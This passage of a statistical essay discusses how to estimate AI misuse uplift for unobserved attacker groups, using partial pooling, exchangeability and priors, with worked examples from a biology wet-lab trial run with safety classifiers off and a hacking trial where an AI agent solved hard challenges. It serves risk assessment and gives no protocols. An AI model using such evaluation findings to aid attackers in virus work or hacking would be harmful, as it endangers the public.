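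An analyst can also decline to make a prediction for an empty stratum. The real experiment on which Gao and colleagues based their simulation covered about 70 of some 12,000 US high schools, and its analysts estimated effects only for those schools. A risk assessor who needs a judgement about specialists cannot leave them out so easily, but can report that the figure is a prediction made without data from any specialists.

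### Exchangeability

The prediction for specialists assumes exchangeability, which Higgins and colleagues define as the judgement that effects may differ but that nothing known beforehand distinguishes their sizes. Here, that means the analyst must have no reason, before seeing any results, to expect more uplift in one stratum than in another. Formally, the joint probability distribution of the strata's uplifts must stay the same if the analyst shuffles the labels.

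*Hierarchical Bayesian Modeling*, a tutorial on the eight schools, gives the condition for partial pooling as having no prior reason to think that any programme worked better than another, or that some programmes were more alike in their effects than others. Both assumptions were plausible for the schools, but they need checking for strata that differ in skill.

Baselines are clearly not exchangeable across strata, because we expect specialists to succeed more often than novices without AI. If an analyst treated them as exchangeable anyway, with a spread of 1 on the log-odds scale, the model would predict that 37% of specialists succeed unaided, half the rate of the professionals in the trial. The model therefore needs skill as a predictor of the baseline, whatever it assumes about uplift. This matters because an odds ratio of 2 adds 17 percentage points at a baseline of 37% but only about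 5 at a baseline of 90%.

Uplift is less clear-cut, since the RAND figures and the review by Chan and colleagues differ on how it changes with skill. An analyst who finds neither convincing may have no idea which stratum gains most, which meets the first part of the condition. But that analyst may still expect uplift to change with skill. If it does, in either direction, specialists should resemble professionals more than they resemble novices, so the second part fails.

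Novices supply 54% of the weight in the common mean, and so in the specialists' estimate, while professionals supply 11%. These weights depend on how many people each stratum had, not on how similar it is to specialists. Professionals probably provide the most relevant information, but they have the least weight because they were the hardest to recruit.

The assumption gets stronger when strata differ on several traits. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026), which covers patient subgroups in medical trials, distinguishes models that pool across the levels of one trait from models that pool across all traits together. Models that pool across all traits assume that the effects of, say, sex and region come from one distribution. Applied to the six attributes in Zhang's profile of attackers, such a model would assume that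 uplift varies about as much with money as with technical skill.

The medical paper describes the regularized horseshoe as an alternative to the normal distribution. It pulls most differences strongly towards zero but lets a few stay large if the data support them. That suits an analyst who thinks one trait matters a great deal and the others hardly at all. It could improve the estimate for professionals if there were enough of them, but not for specialists, for whom there are no data to support a large difference.

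### The objection that some attackers differ in kind

The staff of a state weapons programme differ from student volunteers in skill, but they also have colleagues, equipment, money and years to spend, and they use AI as part of an organisation. Their uplift may therefore not belong to the same distribution as the uplift of three groups of volunteers.

*Understanding exchangeability in statistical modeling* (2022), a post on Gelman's blog, describes a similar argument from 1972, when the statistician Oscar Kempthorne asked whether it was realistic to treat schools as exchangeable even though records showed that they differed widely. Gelman answers that exchangeable schools need not be identical and can differ by any amount, provided that the analyst puts whatever is known about the differences into the model. For example, previous school records can enter as a predictor, and if some groups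 are thought to be similar and others very different, the model can use a mixture of distributions.

Gelman also answers people who reject partial pooling because they doubt exchangeability. In *Multilevel modeling as nonparametric statistics* (2006), he recalls an examiner who raised that doubt about a student's model of the 50 US states. He replies that separate estimates and a single common estimate also treat the states symmetrically, so neither avoids the assumption. He is right, but this shows only that the alternatives are no better. An analyst who knows that specialists are different should drop the symmetry, and there are two main ways to do so.

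One option is to add a predictor. The model then assumes that the remaining differences between strata are exchangeable after accounting for skill, which Higgins and colleagues call partial exchangeability. If the strata have skill scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3, and τ is still 0.5, the specialists' estimate moves from the common mean to a point on a line fitted to the other three strata.

The other is to give the difference between volunteers and specialists its own uncertainty. *Examples of the use of hierarchical modeling to generalize to new settings* (2012) recommends this when a model fitted in one setting has to be applied in another. An extra component of variance represents how much the settings differ. In the table, this component has a standard deviation of 1, twice τ.

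| Assumption about specialists | Estimated log odds ratio (standard deviation) | 95% interval for the odds ratio | Probability that AI helps them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchangeable with the other strata | 0.68 (0.72) | 0.5 to 8 | 83% |
| Exchangeable, plus an extra difference of typical size 1 | 0.68 (1.23) | 0.2 to 22 | 71% |
| On a straight line with skill | −1.18 (2.02) | 0.006 to 16 | 28% |

All three rows use the same 120 people and the same τ. The straight line gives an odds ratio of 0.31, close to the 0.38 from the regression without leftover terms. The line slopes downwards almost entirely because of the eight professionals, whose result partial pooling otherwise mostly sets aside. The slope is therefore poor evidence that AI hinders specialists, and the wide interval reflects that. The narrow interval in the first row is no better justified, because it comes from leaving out the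 well-known fact that specialists are more skilled.

The extra component in the second row better expresses the objection that specialists differ in kind, because it leaves the estimate unchanged but allows for a large error. If threat analysts have reasons to expect less uplift among specialists, they can also move the centre of the prior, say from 0.68 to 0.3. But someone has to choose both the 1 and the 0.3, and because the trial included no specialists, its results cannot supply these values or correct a bad choice. *Strengthening health technology assessment for cancer treatments in Europe* raises the same problem with pooling medical trials. Exchangeability requires that the trials be alike in whatever changes the treatment's effect, and nobody can verify that they are.

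Pooling can reduce error even when groups are unrelated. Charles Stein and Willard James proved around 1960 that, across three or more groups, estimates pulled towards a common value have a lower average squared error than separate estimates. Gelman's post explains that this is less strange than it sounds, because unrelated quantities will usually be far apart, so the estimated spread will be large and the model will hardly pull them together. However, an individual group's estimate can get worse. A pollster who wants all 50 states to be about right can accept that, but a risk assessor may care about one stratum far more than the others, and a lower average error helps little if the error for that stratum is larger.

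## Active Site's pooled analysis of its laboratory trial

Active Site's analysis appears to be the closest published analysis to MRP in a misuse uplift trial. It uses partial pooling across laboratory tasks and predicts uplift on a new task with no data, but it does not pool across kinds of people or predict uplift for a new kind of attacker.

### The trial and its results

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports a randomized trial of 153 adults from the Boston area with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. The researchers gave everyone four hours of training in using AI, then randomly assigned 77 people to work with AI and the internet and 76 to work with the internet alone. The AI models came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, were off. Participants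 had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, from June to August 2025. They worked without protocols or teaching and chose their own materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones.

The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. The middle three form the core sequence, a proxy for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three, a risk ratio of 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). Experts and superforecasters had expected much higher rates.

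The table gives the results for each task, with odds ratios calculated from the published success rates. The last column shows what the risk ratio would have been if everyone in the AI arm had succeeded.

| Task | Success without AI | Success with AI | Risk ratio (95% interval) | Odds ratio | Largest possible risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) | 1.30 | 1.3 |
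| Growing cells | 55% | 69% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) | 1.79 | 1.8 |
| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) | 0.82 | 5.4 |
| Producing virus | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) | 1.65 | 8.4 |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) | 1.65 | 15.2 |

The AI arm did better on four of the five tasks, but chance could explain each difference. The core sequence gives even less information. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* notes that with about 6% of participants succeeding, one or two lucky people can change the result. Two more completions in the AI arm would have put it ahead. The paper calculates, after the fact, that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2 for the core sequence, and a 73% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 3.

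### Four models

The researchers added a Bayesian analysis after seeing the main results, to use all 765 outcomes instead of nine completions. They fitted four models, which differ in whether they estimate each task's baseline and uplift separately or partially pool them across tasks, and in whether they include an effect for each participant.

The researchers compared the models by leave-one-out cross-validation, which predicts each outcome from all the others. The score is the sum of the log probabilities that a model assigned to the observed outcomes, so a score closer to zero is better. They used an approximation that avoids refitting the model for every outcome.

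| | Separate estimates for each task | Partial pooling across tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No participant effects | −364.9 | −362.7 |
| Participant effects | −310.8 | −309.0 |

Active Site chose the model with the best score, which has both participant effects and partial pooling. Participant effects improved the score by about 54 points, and partial pooling added about 2. Each score has a standard error of about 16. The standard error of a difference between two models would be smaller, because both predict the same outcomes, but a gap of 2 points is still close to a tie. The scores therefore support including participant effects but provide little evidence on whether to pool across tasks. They measure only how well the models predict outcomes for people and tasks already in the data.

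The core sequence results show why participant effects matter so much. If success on each task were independent of success on the others, the separate task rates would imply that 2.0% of the AI arm and 1.2% of the internet arm complete all three. The actual rates were several times higher, so the same people tended to succeed repeatedly.

The main argument for partial pooling is that it can make predictions for a sixth task. The cross-validation results also indicate how much pooling took place. Without participant effects, the model with separate estimates fits ten parameters, a baseline and an uplift for each of the five tasks. Partial pooling reduced the effective number of parameters to about seven. The baselines range from 7% to 78%, too far apart for pooling to change them much, so most of the reduction probably comes from pulling the uplift estimates closer together.

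### The estimate for the core sequence

The chosen model estimates a risk ratio of 1.32 for completing the core sequence, with a 95% credible interval from 0.69 to 2.35 and a 78% probability that AI helps. The raw ratio was 0.79, but the estimate is above 1 because the model uses success on the separate tasks, where the AI arm was mostly ahead. Multiplying the raw risk ratios for the three tasks gives about 1.6, which would be the ratio for the whole sequence if the tasks were independent.

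But the tasks were not independent, because participants had to grow cells before they could try to produce virus. If everyone who produced virus had grown cells first, 26% of those who grew cells with AI went on to produce virus, compared with 21% of those who grew cells without it, and the risk ratio for producing virus falls from 1.54 to 1.23. This comparison is rough, because people who needed AI to grow cells may have been less skilled than people who managed without it. Even so, the apparent uplift in producing virus probably double-counts some of the uplift in growing cells.

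The researchers acknowledge that they cannot cleanly separate AI's effect on one task from the effects of prerequisites, timing and participants' choices about what to attempt. Participant effects account for general ability, but not for a rule that prevents people who fail one task from attempting another.

### Predicting a task that nobody attempted

The researchers also used the model to predict AI's effect on a "typical" reverse-genetics task (making a virus from its genetic sequence) outside the trial. As with the specialists in the invented trial, the model first draws plausible values for the common uplift and the spread between tasks, then a baseline and an uplift for the new task, then a set of new participants. It then calculates the ratio of their success rates with and without AI. Repeating this many times gave a risk ratio of 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62,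 and an 85.5% probability that AI helps.

The researchers conclude from the upper end of this interval that the trial likely rules out effects larger than 2.62-fold. (The interval for the raw core-sequence result also ends at 2.62, by coincidence.) In their discussion, they apply this limit to average uplift across tasks, but the prediction was for one new task. Under the model, there is also still a 2.5% probability that the ratio is higher than 2.62.

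### How far the 2.62-fold limit applies

The upper limit on the risk ratio depends on the task. A risk ratio of 2.62 is impossible if more than 38% of people succeed without AI, which was true of both measuring liquids and growing cells. If the odds ratio is the same for every task, those two tasks supply 54% of the information about it. The limit for harder tasks therefore relies on the assumption that AI multiplies the odds of success by similar amounts for growing cells and for assembling DNA. At the same odds ratio, a task with a lower baseline has a larger risk ratio, so the limit should be higher for a task that few people can do unaided than for a typical one.

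It also depends on the prior for τ, which here measures the spread of uplift between tasks. Five tasks give little information about τ. The table uses the odds ratios above and the approximate pooling formula to show what different values of τ imply for a new task that 10% of people complete without AI. The last column gives the probability that five tasks would produce odds ratios at least as similar as those in the trial.

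| Spread between tasks (τ) | 95% interval for the risk ratio | Probability that it exceeds 2.62 | Probability of results this similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.97 to 1.84 | below 0.1% | 32% |
| 0.25 | 0.74 to 2.30 | 0.7% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 0.47 to 3.25 | 8% | 8% |
| 1 | 0.17 to 5.77 | 23% | 1% |

A τ of 1 is hard to reconcile with the results, so the trial is evidence against very large differences between tasks. A τ of 0.5 is less likely than a smaller one but still plausible, and it gives an 8% probability that the risk ratio exceeds the limit. The calculation treats results from the same people as independent, which makes the evidence against a large τ look stronger than it is. The paper calls its priors "weakly informative" without giving their values, although the researchers have published their code. They found similar pooled estimates across all four models, but this tests the structure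 of the model rather than its priors.

AI's effect on a whole project could exceed the limit for one task. If AI multiplied the success rate by 1.42 on each of three independent tasks, it would multiply the chance of completing all three by 2.9. The trial also left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, where AI might help more or less than it did on the tested tasks.

The limit applies to people like the participants, who were nearly all novices. Participant effects let people's chances of success differ, but the model assumes that AI multiplies everyone's odds on a given task by the same amount. With an odds ratio of 1.5, the risk ratio is 1.45 for someone who starts at 7% but only 1.07 for someone who starts at 80%. The model would therefore predict a small risk ratio for experts even if AI helped them a great deal, because the trial had no experts whose results could correct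 the prediction.

Attackers may also be more persistent than volunteers. Among the 128 participants who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of those with AI access grew cells, compared with 63% of those without it. The gap is 17 percentage points, compared with 14 for all participants. But AI access could have affected who kept attending, so the AI and non-AI groups in this subset may be less comparable than the original arms.

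Luca Righetti, a senior author of the trial, gives another reason for caution in a post for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems. A trial's result depends on both what a model can do and how well participants use it, and many people may be slow to learn to use it. About 40% of the AI arm never uploaded an image, although photographs might have helped them find mistakes. Righetti therefore thinks trials may underestimate what AI can do outside them, but stresses that the result still suggests lower risk than most experts had inferred from benchmarks.

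The trial used models from mid-2025, which often gave participants wrong DNA sequences and materials for the DNA assembly task, the only task on which the AI arm did worse. A newer model that made fewer of these mistakes could change the result for that task considerably.

### Tests for differences between participants

As with biology experience and non-verbal reasoning, the researchers found no significant evidence that uplift depended on experience with AI. They ran these tests only on the cell-growing task because too few people succeeded at the three hardest tasks. Each standard deviation of self-reported AI experience multiplied the odds ratio for uplift by 0.57, with a 95% interval from 0.28 to 1.16. Experienced users may therefore have gained less, although one might expect them to gain more.

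Such tests can reliably detect only very large differences. For biology experience, the published interval of 0.34 to 1.36 implies a standard error of about 0.35 in log-odds. A test with this precision has at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if each standard deviation of experience multiplies the odds ratio by 2.7 or more, or by 0.37 or less. If each standard deviation of experience halved the odds ratio, the test would miss the difference about half the time.

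A more precise test would still describe only the range of experience in the sample. On the 30-point scale, 84% of participants scored between 0 and 10, and much of their experience was in using pipettes. On the six-point scales for the other skills, the average was about 0.5 for growing cells, 0.6 for assembling DNA and less than 0.2 for producing virus. Nobody reported a doctorate, and only 22 people reported a bachelor's or master's degree. Of those 22, 15 were in the AI arm, so a stratum of graduates would have just seven people in the control arm. The entry rules excluded anyone with more than two weeks of relevant experience, so the trial could not show whether skilled people gain more or less from AI than novices do.

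Righetti thinks the trial offers insight into other threats, partly because AI systems' benchmark scores are highly correlated across fields. That correlation is a reason to expect a model that is good at one subject to be good at another, but it is not evidence about whether an expert benefits as much as a novice from the same model.

### Pooling in two other projects

Novices gained much more in the study by Zhang and colleagues, a collaboration between the AI data company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. Their average score was more than five times as high with AI as without it on the virology test, and about four times as high on the human pathogen test. Both ratios exceed the 2.62-fold limit, but that limit is for laboratory work, and these tasks were done on a computer. An analyst who treated laboratory and computer tasks as exchangeable would have predicted far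 too little uplift on the computer tests. On a long virology design task, however, the AI arm scored slightly lower than the control arm (0.534 against 0.582), probably because the researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper.

In the study, ten people without a science or engineering background answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between working with and without AI. A second group of 47 people with technical backgrounds worked on coding and design tasks, typically one task each and in a single arm. For measures such as response length and confidence, the researchers used multilevel models (also called mixed models) with effects for participants and for questions within each benchmark. These effects serve the same purpose as the participant and task effects in the laboratory trial.

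Only ten people answered the written questions, so a large number of answers can make the estimate precise for those ten without showing how much novices differ. But in the alternating design each person worked both with and without AI, so a model could estimate how much uplift varies from person to person. An interval for other novices should include that variation.

Multilevel models can also analyse tests of AI systems that involve no human participants. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute developed the software package *HiBayES* for this purpose. These tests often have several layers, with repeated attempts at each question, questions within subjects, and several AI systems answering the same questions. A single task can cost hundreds of dollars to run, so the data are often sparse. In one demonstration, the researchers estimated how reasoning effort affected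 four AI systems on GAIA, a benchmark for AI agents, where the systems always solved some tasks and never solved others. A success rate of 0% or 100% has infinite log-odds, but partial pooling can give such a task a finite estimate, as it does for a stratum where everyone fails.

The institute suggests that HiBayES could eventually predict the results of uplift trials from automated benchmarks. This would be difficult because the models in Active Site's trial did well on biology benchmarks but gave novices at most modest help in the laboratory. To learn how benchmark scores relate to uplift, analysts would need several trials, each with benchmark results for the models it tested.

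### What post-stratification would need

To turn Active Site's analysis into an estimate for attackers, analysts would need to add the following:

- An uplift term for each kind of person, alongside the one for each task. The existing data could support a model that divides novices by their experience with biology and AI and uses all five tasks, but at most 25 people scored above 10 for biology experience.
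- Skilled participants, or an explicit assumption about their uplift. Active Site has suggested extending its method to other skill levels, such as PhD students. Righetti expects trials with teams of experts to be substantially harder, because recruitment is more difficult and success at novel research is harder to define than success at an established procedure. The novice trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year.
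- A success rate without AI for each stratum, on a task close enough to the attack, to convert the stratum's odds ratio into percentage points.
- Each stratum's share of the attackers whom the assessor is worried about. The trial's own mix of participants cannot supply these shares, since it reflects who lived near Boston and was free to spend eight weeks in a laboratory.

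## The influence of priors when data are thin

Every unknown quantity in a Bayesian model needs a prior, which is a probability distribution over the values that were plausible before the trial. With plenty of data, most reasonable priors lead to nearly the same answer. The choice of prior matters more for a stratum with no participants, because its estimate depends on the common uplift, which a small trial measures only roughly, and on the between-stratum spread τ, which a trial with three or four strata barely measures.

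### Why three strata provide little information about τ

The estimates for specialists in the invented trial used a τ of 0.5, and the table repeats the calculation with a smaller and a larger value. The second column shows how much uplift would vary, with 95% of strata having an odds ratio within the given factor of the typical one. The last column compares how probable the trial's results are under each value of τ.

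| τ | 95% of strata within a factor of | 95% interval for specialists' odds ratio | Probability that AI helps them | Probability of the trial's results, relative to τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.94 to 4.9 | 97% | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 0.48 to 8.2 | 83% | 0.83 |
| 1 | 7.1 | 0.15 to 20 | 67% | 0.59 |

With a τ of 0.1, an assessor would conclude that AI almost certainly raises specialists' odds of success, but by less than fivefold. With a τ of 1, the same data from 120 participants are compatible with AI cutting those odds to a seventh or multiplying them by 20. The trial's results are only 1.7 times as probable under the smaller value, so they can't establish which value is right.

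Recruiting more people to the same strata would not solve this. Even if a trial measured the uplift in the three observed strata exactly, the analyst would still have to estimate τ from three numbers, and a 95% confidence interval for τ would run from about half their standard deviation to about six times it. With eight strata, the interval would run from about 0.7 to 2 times the observed standard deviation, so the number of strata matters more than the number of people.

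A full analysis calculates the specialists' estimate for every possible τ and averages these estimates, weighting each τ by its prior probability multiplied by the probability of the trial's results under it. When the trial's results are almost equally probable across a wide range of τ, the prior mostly determines the weights. The Stan guide *Multilevel regression and poststratification* warns that these models can be hard to fit with few groups unless the prior for the spread is strong.

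### Choosing a prior for τ

Four kinds of prior for τ are common. A half-normal prior is the right-hand half of a bell curve centred on zero, so small values of τ are the most plausible and very large ones are almost impossible. A half-Cauchy prior has a similar peak but a much longer tail. An exponential prior falls steadily from zero, and an analyst can set it by naming a value and the chance that τ exceeds it. Gao, Kennedy and colleagues (2019), in *Improving multilevel regression and poststratification with structured priors*, used this kind in one simulation, with a 10% chance that the standard deviation was above 1. An inverse-gamma prior applies to τ² and has long been popular, partly because it is mathematically convenient.

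The next table shows the results of applying these priors, and a uniform prior over all values of τ, to the invented trial. The calculations use the same approximate formulas as before and assume no prior information about the common uplift.

| Prior for τ | Median of τ after the trial | 95% interval for specialists' odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Half-normal, scale 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.49 to 7.4 |
| Exponential, 10% chance that τ is above 1 | 0.25 | 0.46 to 7.6 |
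| Half-normal, scale 1 | 0.49 | 0.20 to 14 |
| Half-Cauchy, scale 1 | 0.49 | 0.12 to 21 |
| Inverse-gamma, both parameters 1 | 0.97 | 0.07 to 35 |
| Inverse-gamma, both parameters 0.001 | 0.23 | 0.17 to 15 |
| Inverse-gamma, both parameters 0.000001 | 0.04 | 0.44 to 7.3 |
| Uniform | 1.4 | below a millionth to above a million |

The inverse-gamma rows show the problem that *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models* (Gelman, 2006) found with this family. Analysts often set both parameters to the same tiny number to try to make the prior neutral, but the data can never rule out a τ of zero, and the smaller the number, the more weight the prior puts on values close to zero. Reducing the number from 0.001 to 0.000001 halves the upper end of the specialists' interval, and nothing about uplift could justify one choice over the other.

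The effect of an inverse-gamma prior with both parameters set to 1 depends on the units. When Gelman applied it to Rubin's eight schools, it confined τ to between about 0.5 and 5 test points. Under a uniform prior, the data supported values up to about 20, so the inverse-gamma prior pulled the schools' estimates too close together. On the log-odds scale, a τ of 0.5 is already substantial, so the same prior pushes the strata's estimates apart.

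The uniform prior worked well for the eight schools, but when Gelman kept only the first three, it produced a long tail of unreasonably high values. With only one or two groups, it gives no usable answer. A half-Cauchy prior with a scale of 25 points, slightly more than he expected τ to be, removed most of the tail. He recommended starting with a uniform prior if there are at least about five groups, and otherwise using the half-t family, which includes the half-Cauchy. In the simulations in *Selection of inverse gamma and half-t priors for hierarchical models* (2021), half-t priors usually gave less biased estimates of the standard deviation, but inverse-gamma priors gave shorter intervals that generally contained the truth about as often.

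The most relevant test for attackers is in Bruch and Felderer (2022), *Prior Choice for the Variance Parameter in the Multilevel Regression and Poststratification*. They simulated surveys of 1,000 people, divided by four traits into 500 strata, and tried to recover a population proportion of 50%. When selection into the survey was moderate, 44% of strata were empty and nearly every prior gave an estimate close to 50%. When selection was much stronger, 78% of strata were empty. The uniform prior then gave an average estimate of 23% and produced no estimate in 112 of 1,000 simulations. Half-Cauchy priors with scales of 5 and 25 gave 35% and 30%.

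Bruch and Felderer got their best results by constraining the spread moderately, with scales of about 5 for the two traits that strongly affected the outcome and much smaller scales for the other two. Half-normal, half-t, uniform and inverse chi-squared priors (a version of the inverse-gamma) all gave about 44% with settings like these, while an extremely tight prior gave 3%, so the scale mattered more than the shape. The invented trial shows the same pattern. The half-normal with a scale of 0.5 and the exponential prior agree closely, but doubling the half-normal's scale nearly doubles the upper end of the interval.

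These simulations support moderately constraining priors in general, but their numbers do not carry over to uplift. Bruch and Felderer also tested a half-normal prior with a scale of 1, which Gelman had recommended in 2020 for cases with few groups where large values are implausible. It gave 40%, because the two main traits had a true spread of about 5 in log-odds. A spread that large would be extraordinary for uplift, because odds ratios would differ between strata by factors of hundreds or more. The researchers also chose their best scales by looking at estimates across the simulated surveys, which a risk assessor with one small trial cannot do. Even with those scales, the average estimate was about six points too low.

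When strata differ on several traits, each trait has its own spread, and a trait with two levels provides almost no information about that spread. In an agricultural experiment with nine sources of variation, Gelman gave all nine standard deviations one half-Cauchy prior and estimated its scale from the data. This produced much more precise estimates than separate uniform priors did. *Bayesian hierarchical weighting adjustment and survey inference* (2017) reports a similar gain in surveys, where the spread for a trait with few levels, such as sex, was sensitive to its prior until the priors shared a common parameter. For attackers, a shared prior would let the data on skill inform the spread for money or time, but it helps only if uplift varies by similar amounts across those traits.

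### Structured priors for ordered traits

The pooling used so far treats skill tiers as unordered labels, whereas a structured prior links adjacent tiers. In a random walk, the uplift at each tier equals the uplift at the tier below plus a random step. In an autoregressive prior, only a fraction ρ of the lower tier's deviation from the average carries over. A ρ of 0 gives unordered tiers, and a ρ of 1 gives the random walk.

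In the invented trial, a random walk with a typical step of 0.5 gives specialists an estimated log odds ratio of 0.52, an odds ratio of 1.7, with a 95% interval from 0.34 to 8.3. Compared with the model that treats skill levels as unordered, the professionals' weight in this estimate rises from 11% to 18%, and the novices' weight falls from 54% to 41%. The estimate is slightly lower because the professionals' poor result counts for more. The random walk's best guess for specialists is the estimate for professionals, with one more step of uncertainty, whereas the straight line fitted earlier assumes that a downward trend with skill continues.

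Gao, Kennedy and colleagues tested these priors in simulated opinion polls with 12 age groups. In separate scenarios, support rose with age, fell and then rose, or rose and then fell. They varied the expected share of people over 60 in the sample from 5% to 82%, compared with 33% in a representative sample. With 100 respondents and too many older people, the random walk prior reduced bias for middle-aged groups by close to 10 percentage points compared with a prior that ignored the order of the age groups. With too few older people, it reduced bias by a few points in every age group. The gains shrank as the sample grew, and estimates for the whole population barely changed in most cases.

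Two results limit how much structured priors can help with uplift estimates. The researchers found no significant difference between the priors when they repeated the experiment with three and six age groups, and a trial is unlikely to have more than a few skill tiers. The improvement was also less consistent when the sample was small and severely underrepresented the oldest people, the case most like a trial without specialists. But structured priors seem to do little harm when the structure is absent. Gao and colleagues tried one that linked neighbouring areas of Massachusetts, and when opinion did not vary smoothly across the map, the results were almost the same as without it.

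*Generalizing Couple-Randomized Trials Under Limited Overlap and Missing Partner Linkage* offers a different remedy, based on deriving the bias caused by pulling thin strata towards the trial average. Each stratum's contribution to the bias is its population share, times the weight not given to its own data, times the gap between the trial's average effect and the stratum's true effect. An empty stratum has no data to weight, so the whole gap remains. The paper therefore puts a weak prior directly on the effect of each trait. In the invented trial, this could be a prior on the change in log odds ratio with each step in skill, centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.5. The specialists' odds ratio is then 1.1, with an interval from 0.1 to 13. That is far less extreme than the estimate of 0.31 from the unrestricted line, but an assessor would have to defend the choice of 0.5.

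### Priors for the average uplift

Pooling pulls thin strata towards the common uplift, so the prior for the common uplift affects them all. A sceptical prior puts most probability near zero uplift, a neutral prior allows a wide range in both directions, and a precautionary prior is centred on substantial uplift. The table applies one prior of each kind to the invented trial, with τ fixed at 0.5. The standard deviation in log-odds is 0.5 for the sceptical and precautionary priors and 1.5 for the neutral one.

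| Prior for the common uplift | Centre (odds ratio) | Common odds ratio after the trial | 95% interval for specialists | Probability that specialists' odds ratio is above 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 1 | 1.4 | 0.41 to 4.6 | 11% |
| Neutral | 1 | 1.8 | 0.46 to 7.3 | 24% |
| Precautionary | 4 | 2.9 | 0.85 to 9.6 | 47% |

Errors caused by sceptical and precautionary priors harm different people. If a sceptical prior hides real uplift, a developer may release a model without adequate safeguards, and people may be harmed in an attack as a result. If a precautionary prior makes uplift appear where there is none, the developer loses revenue, and legitimate biologists or security researchers lose access to a useful tool or face more refusals. A neutral prior gives the data more weight, so with 120 participants its errors come mainly from chance and can either overstate or understate uplift.

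Medical statisticians often favour sceptical priors, which are centred on no effect, because they make it harder for a drug company to show that its product works. This protects patients from useless drugs. An AI developer assessing misuse usually benefits from finding no effect, so copying the medical convention would lower the developer's burden of proof.

A precautionary prior is not the right default because it mixes two judgements, how much uplift is likely and how bad it would be to underestimate it, and readers cannot separate them in the resulting probability. Assessors can instead use the best available forecast as the prior and lower the probability of harm at which they act. This keeps the caution visible and lets others dispute the forecast and the threshold separately.

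### Expert forecasts as a prior

Forecasts are an obvious source for a prior, and the Active Site trial provides a rare test of them. For the Forecasting Research Institute study *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the trial's result before it was known. The table shows their median forecasts of how many novices would complete the three core tasks, with the odds ratio implied by each pair of medians in the last column.

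| | Internet only | With AI | Implied odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.2 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.6 |
| All respondents | 12% | 27% | 2.7 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.78 |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. Virologists overestimated the novices most, but the groups were small and the differences between them noisy. The superforecasters' median was close to the observed rate for the internet-only group but much too high for the AI group. If their 16% had been the true rate, the chance of seeing four or fewer completions among the 77 people with AI would have been about 0.4%. The forecasts of relative uplift are harder to dismiss, because the respondents' medians imply a risk ratio of 2.25, which is inside the trial's wide interval.

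Suppose an analyst had used the overall forecast as a prior, centred on an odds ratio of 2.7 with a standard deviation of 0.5 in log-odds. Updating on the core-sequence result would give an estimated odds ratio of about 1.8, even though people with AI did slightly worse in the trial. The prior would have about two thirds of the weight in that estimate. An analyst who reported only the 1.8 would mostly be reporting the opinions of 77 people, whose median forecast for the AI group was five times too high.

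After the trial, Parry and colleagues surveyed 65 of the respondents again, once they knew the result and had seen one another's forecasts. For a repeat of the trial with 2026 models, the median forecast for the AI group was 7%, and the middle half of forecasts lay between 6% and 7.5%. That range is 1.5 percentage points wide, or about one participant in an arm of 77. It measures disagreement among forecasters, so it understates the uncertainty about a new trial's result. The forecasters had also all adjusted to the same surprising result, so their 65 forecasts carry far less information than 65 independent ones would.

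### Earlier trials as a prior

Data from an earlier trial can inform the prior, but they measure the uplift from particular AI systems, and later systems may give much more. Analysts usually discount the old data, for instance by giving each earlier participant a tenth of the weight of a new one. This multiplies the standard error of the old estimate by √10, or about 3.2.

RAND's hacking trial is a case where discounting fails, even though the discounted prior looks wide enough to cover any effect. With the success rates assumed earlier (30% to 48% for novices on the easiest chain), the log odds ratio is 0.77 with a standard error of about 0.47. Counting each participant as a tenth of a participant raises the standard error to 1.5, which gives a prior with a 95% range for the odds ratio from about 0.1 to 40.

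In the follow-up test by Sperisen and colleagues, however, the programming agent Claude Code, running Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models, solved even the harder challenges, which almost nobody in the original trial had finished in the eight hours allowed. Its operators used simple prompts with no meaningful hacking knowledge and intervened mainly when a process hung. If novices with such an agent completed a hard chain 90% of the time, compared with 2% without AI, the odds ratio would be about 440, far outside the range of the discounted prior. Discounting widens the prior but leaves it centred on the uplift from chatbots in 2025.

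The follow-up tested the AI system with no control group and no recruited novices, so it does not measure uplift directly. Sperisen and colleagues note that some non-technical people may still find it daunting to install and run the agent, and that the challenges had no active defenders, who may also benefit from AI. The follow-up is still strong evidence that the centre of the prior has to move, but an analyst cannot use the earlier trial to estimate how far. It is safer to reuse that trial's control group, because how often novices succeed without AI at a fixed set of challenges should change slowly. A better estimate of that baseline makes any new estimate of uplift in percentage points more precise.

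### False positives and the lesson from basket trials

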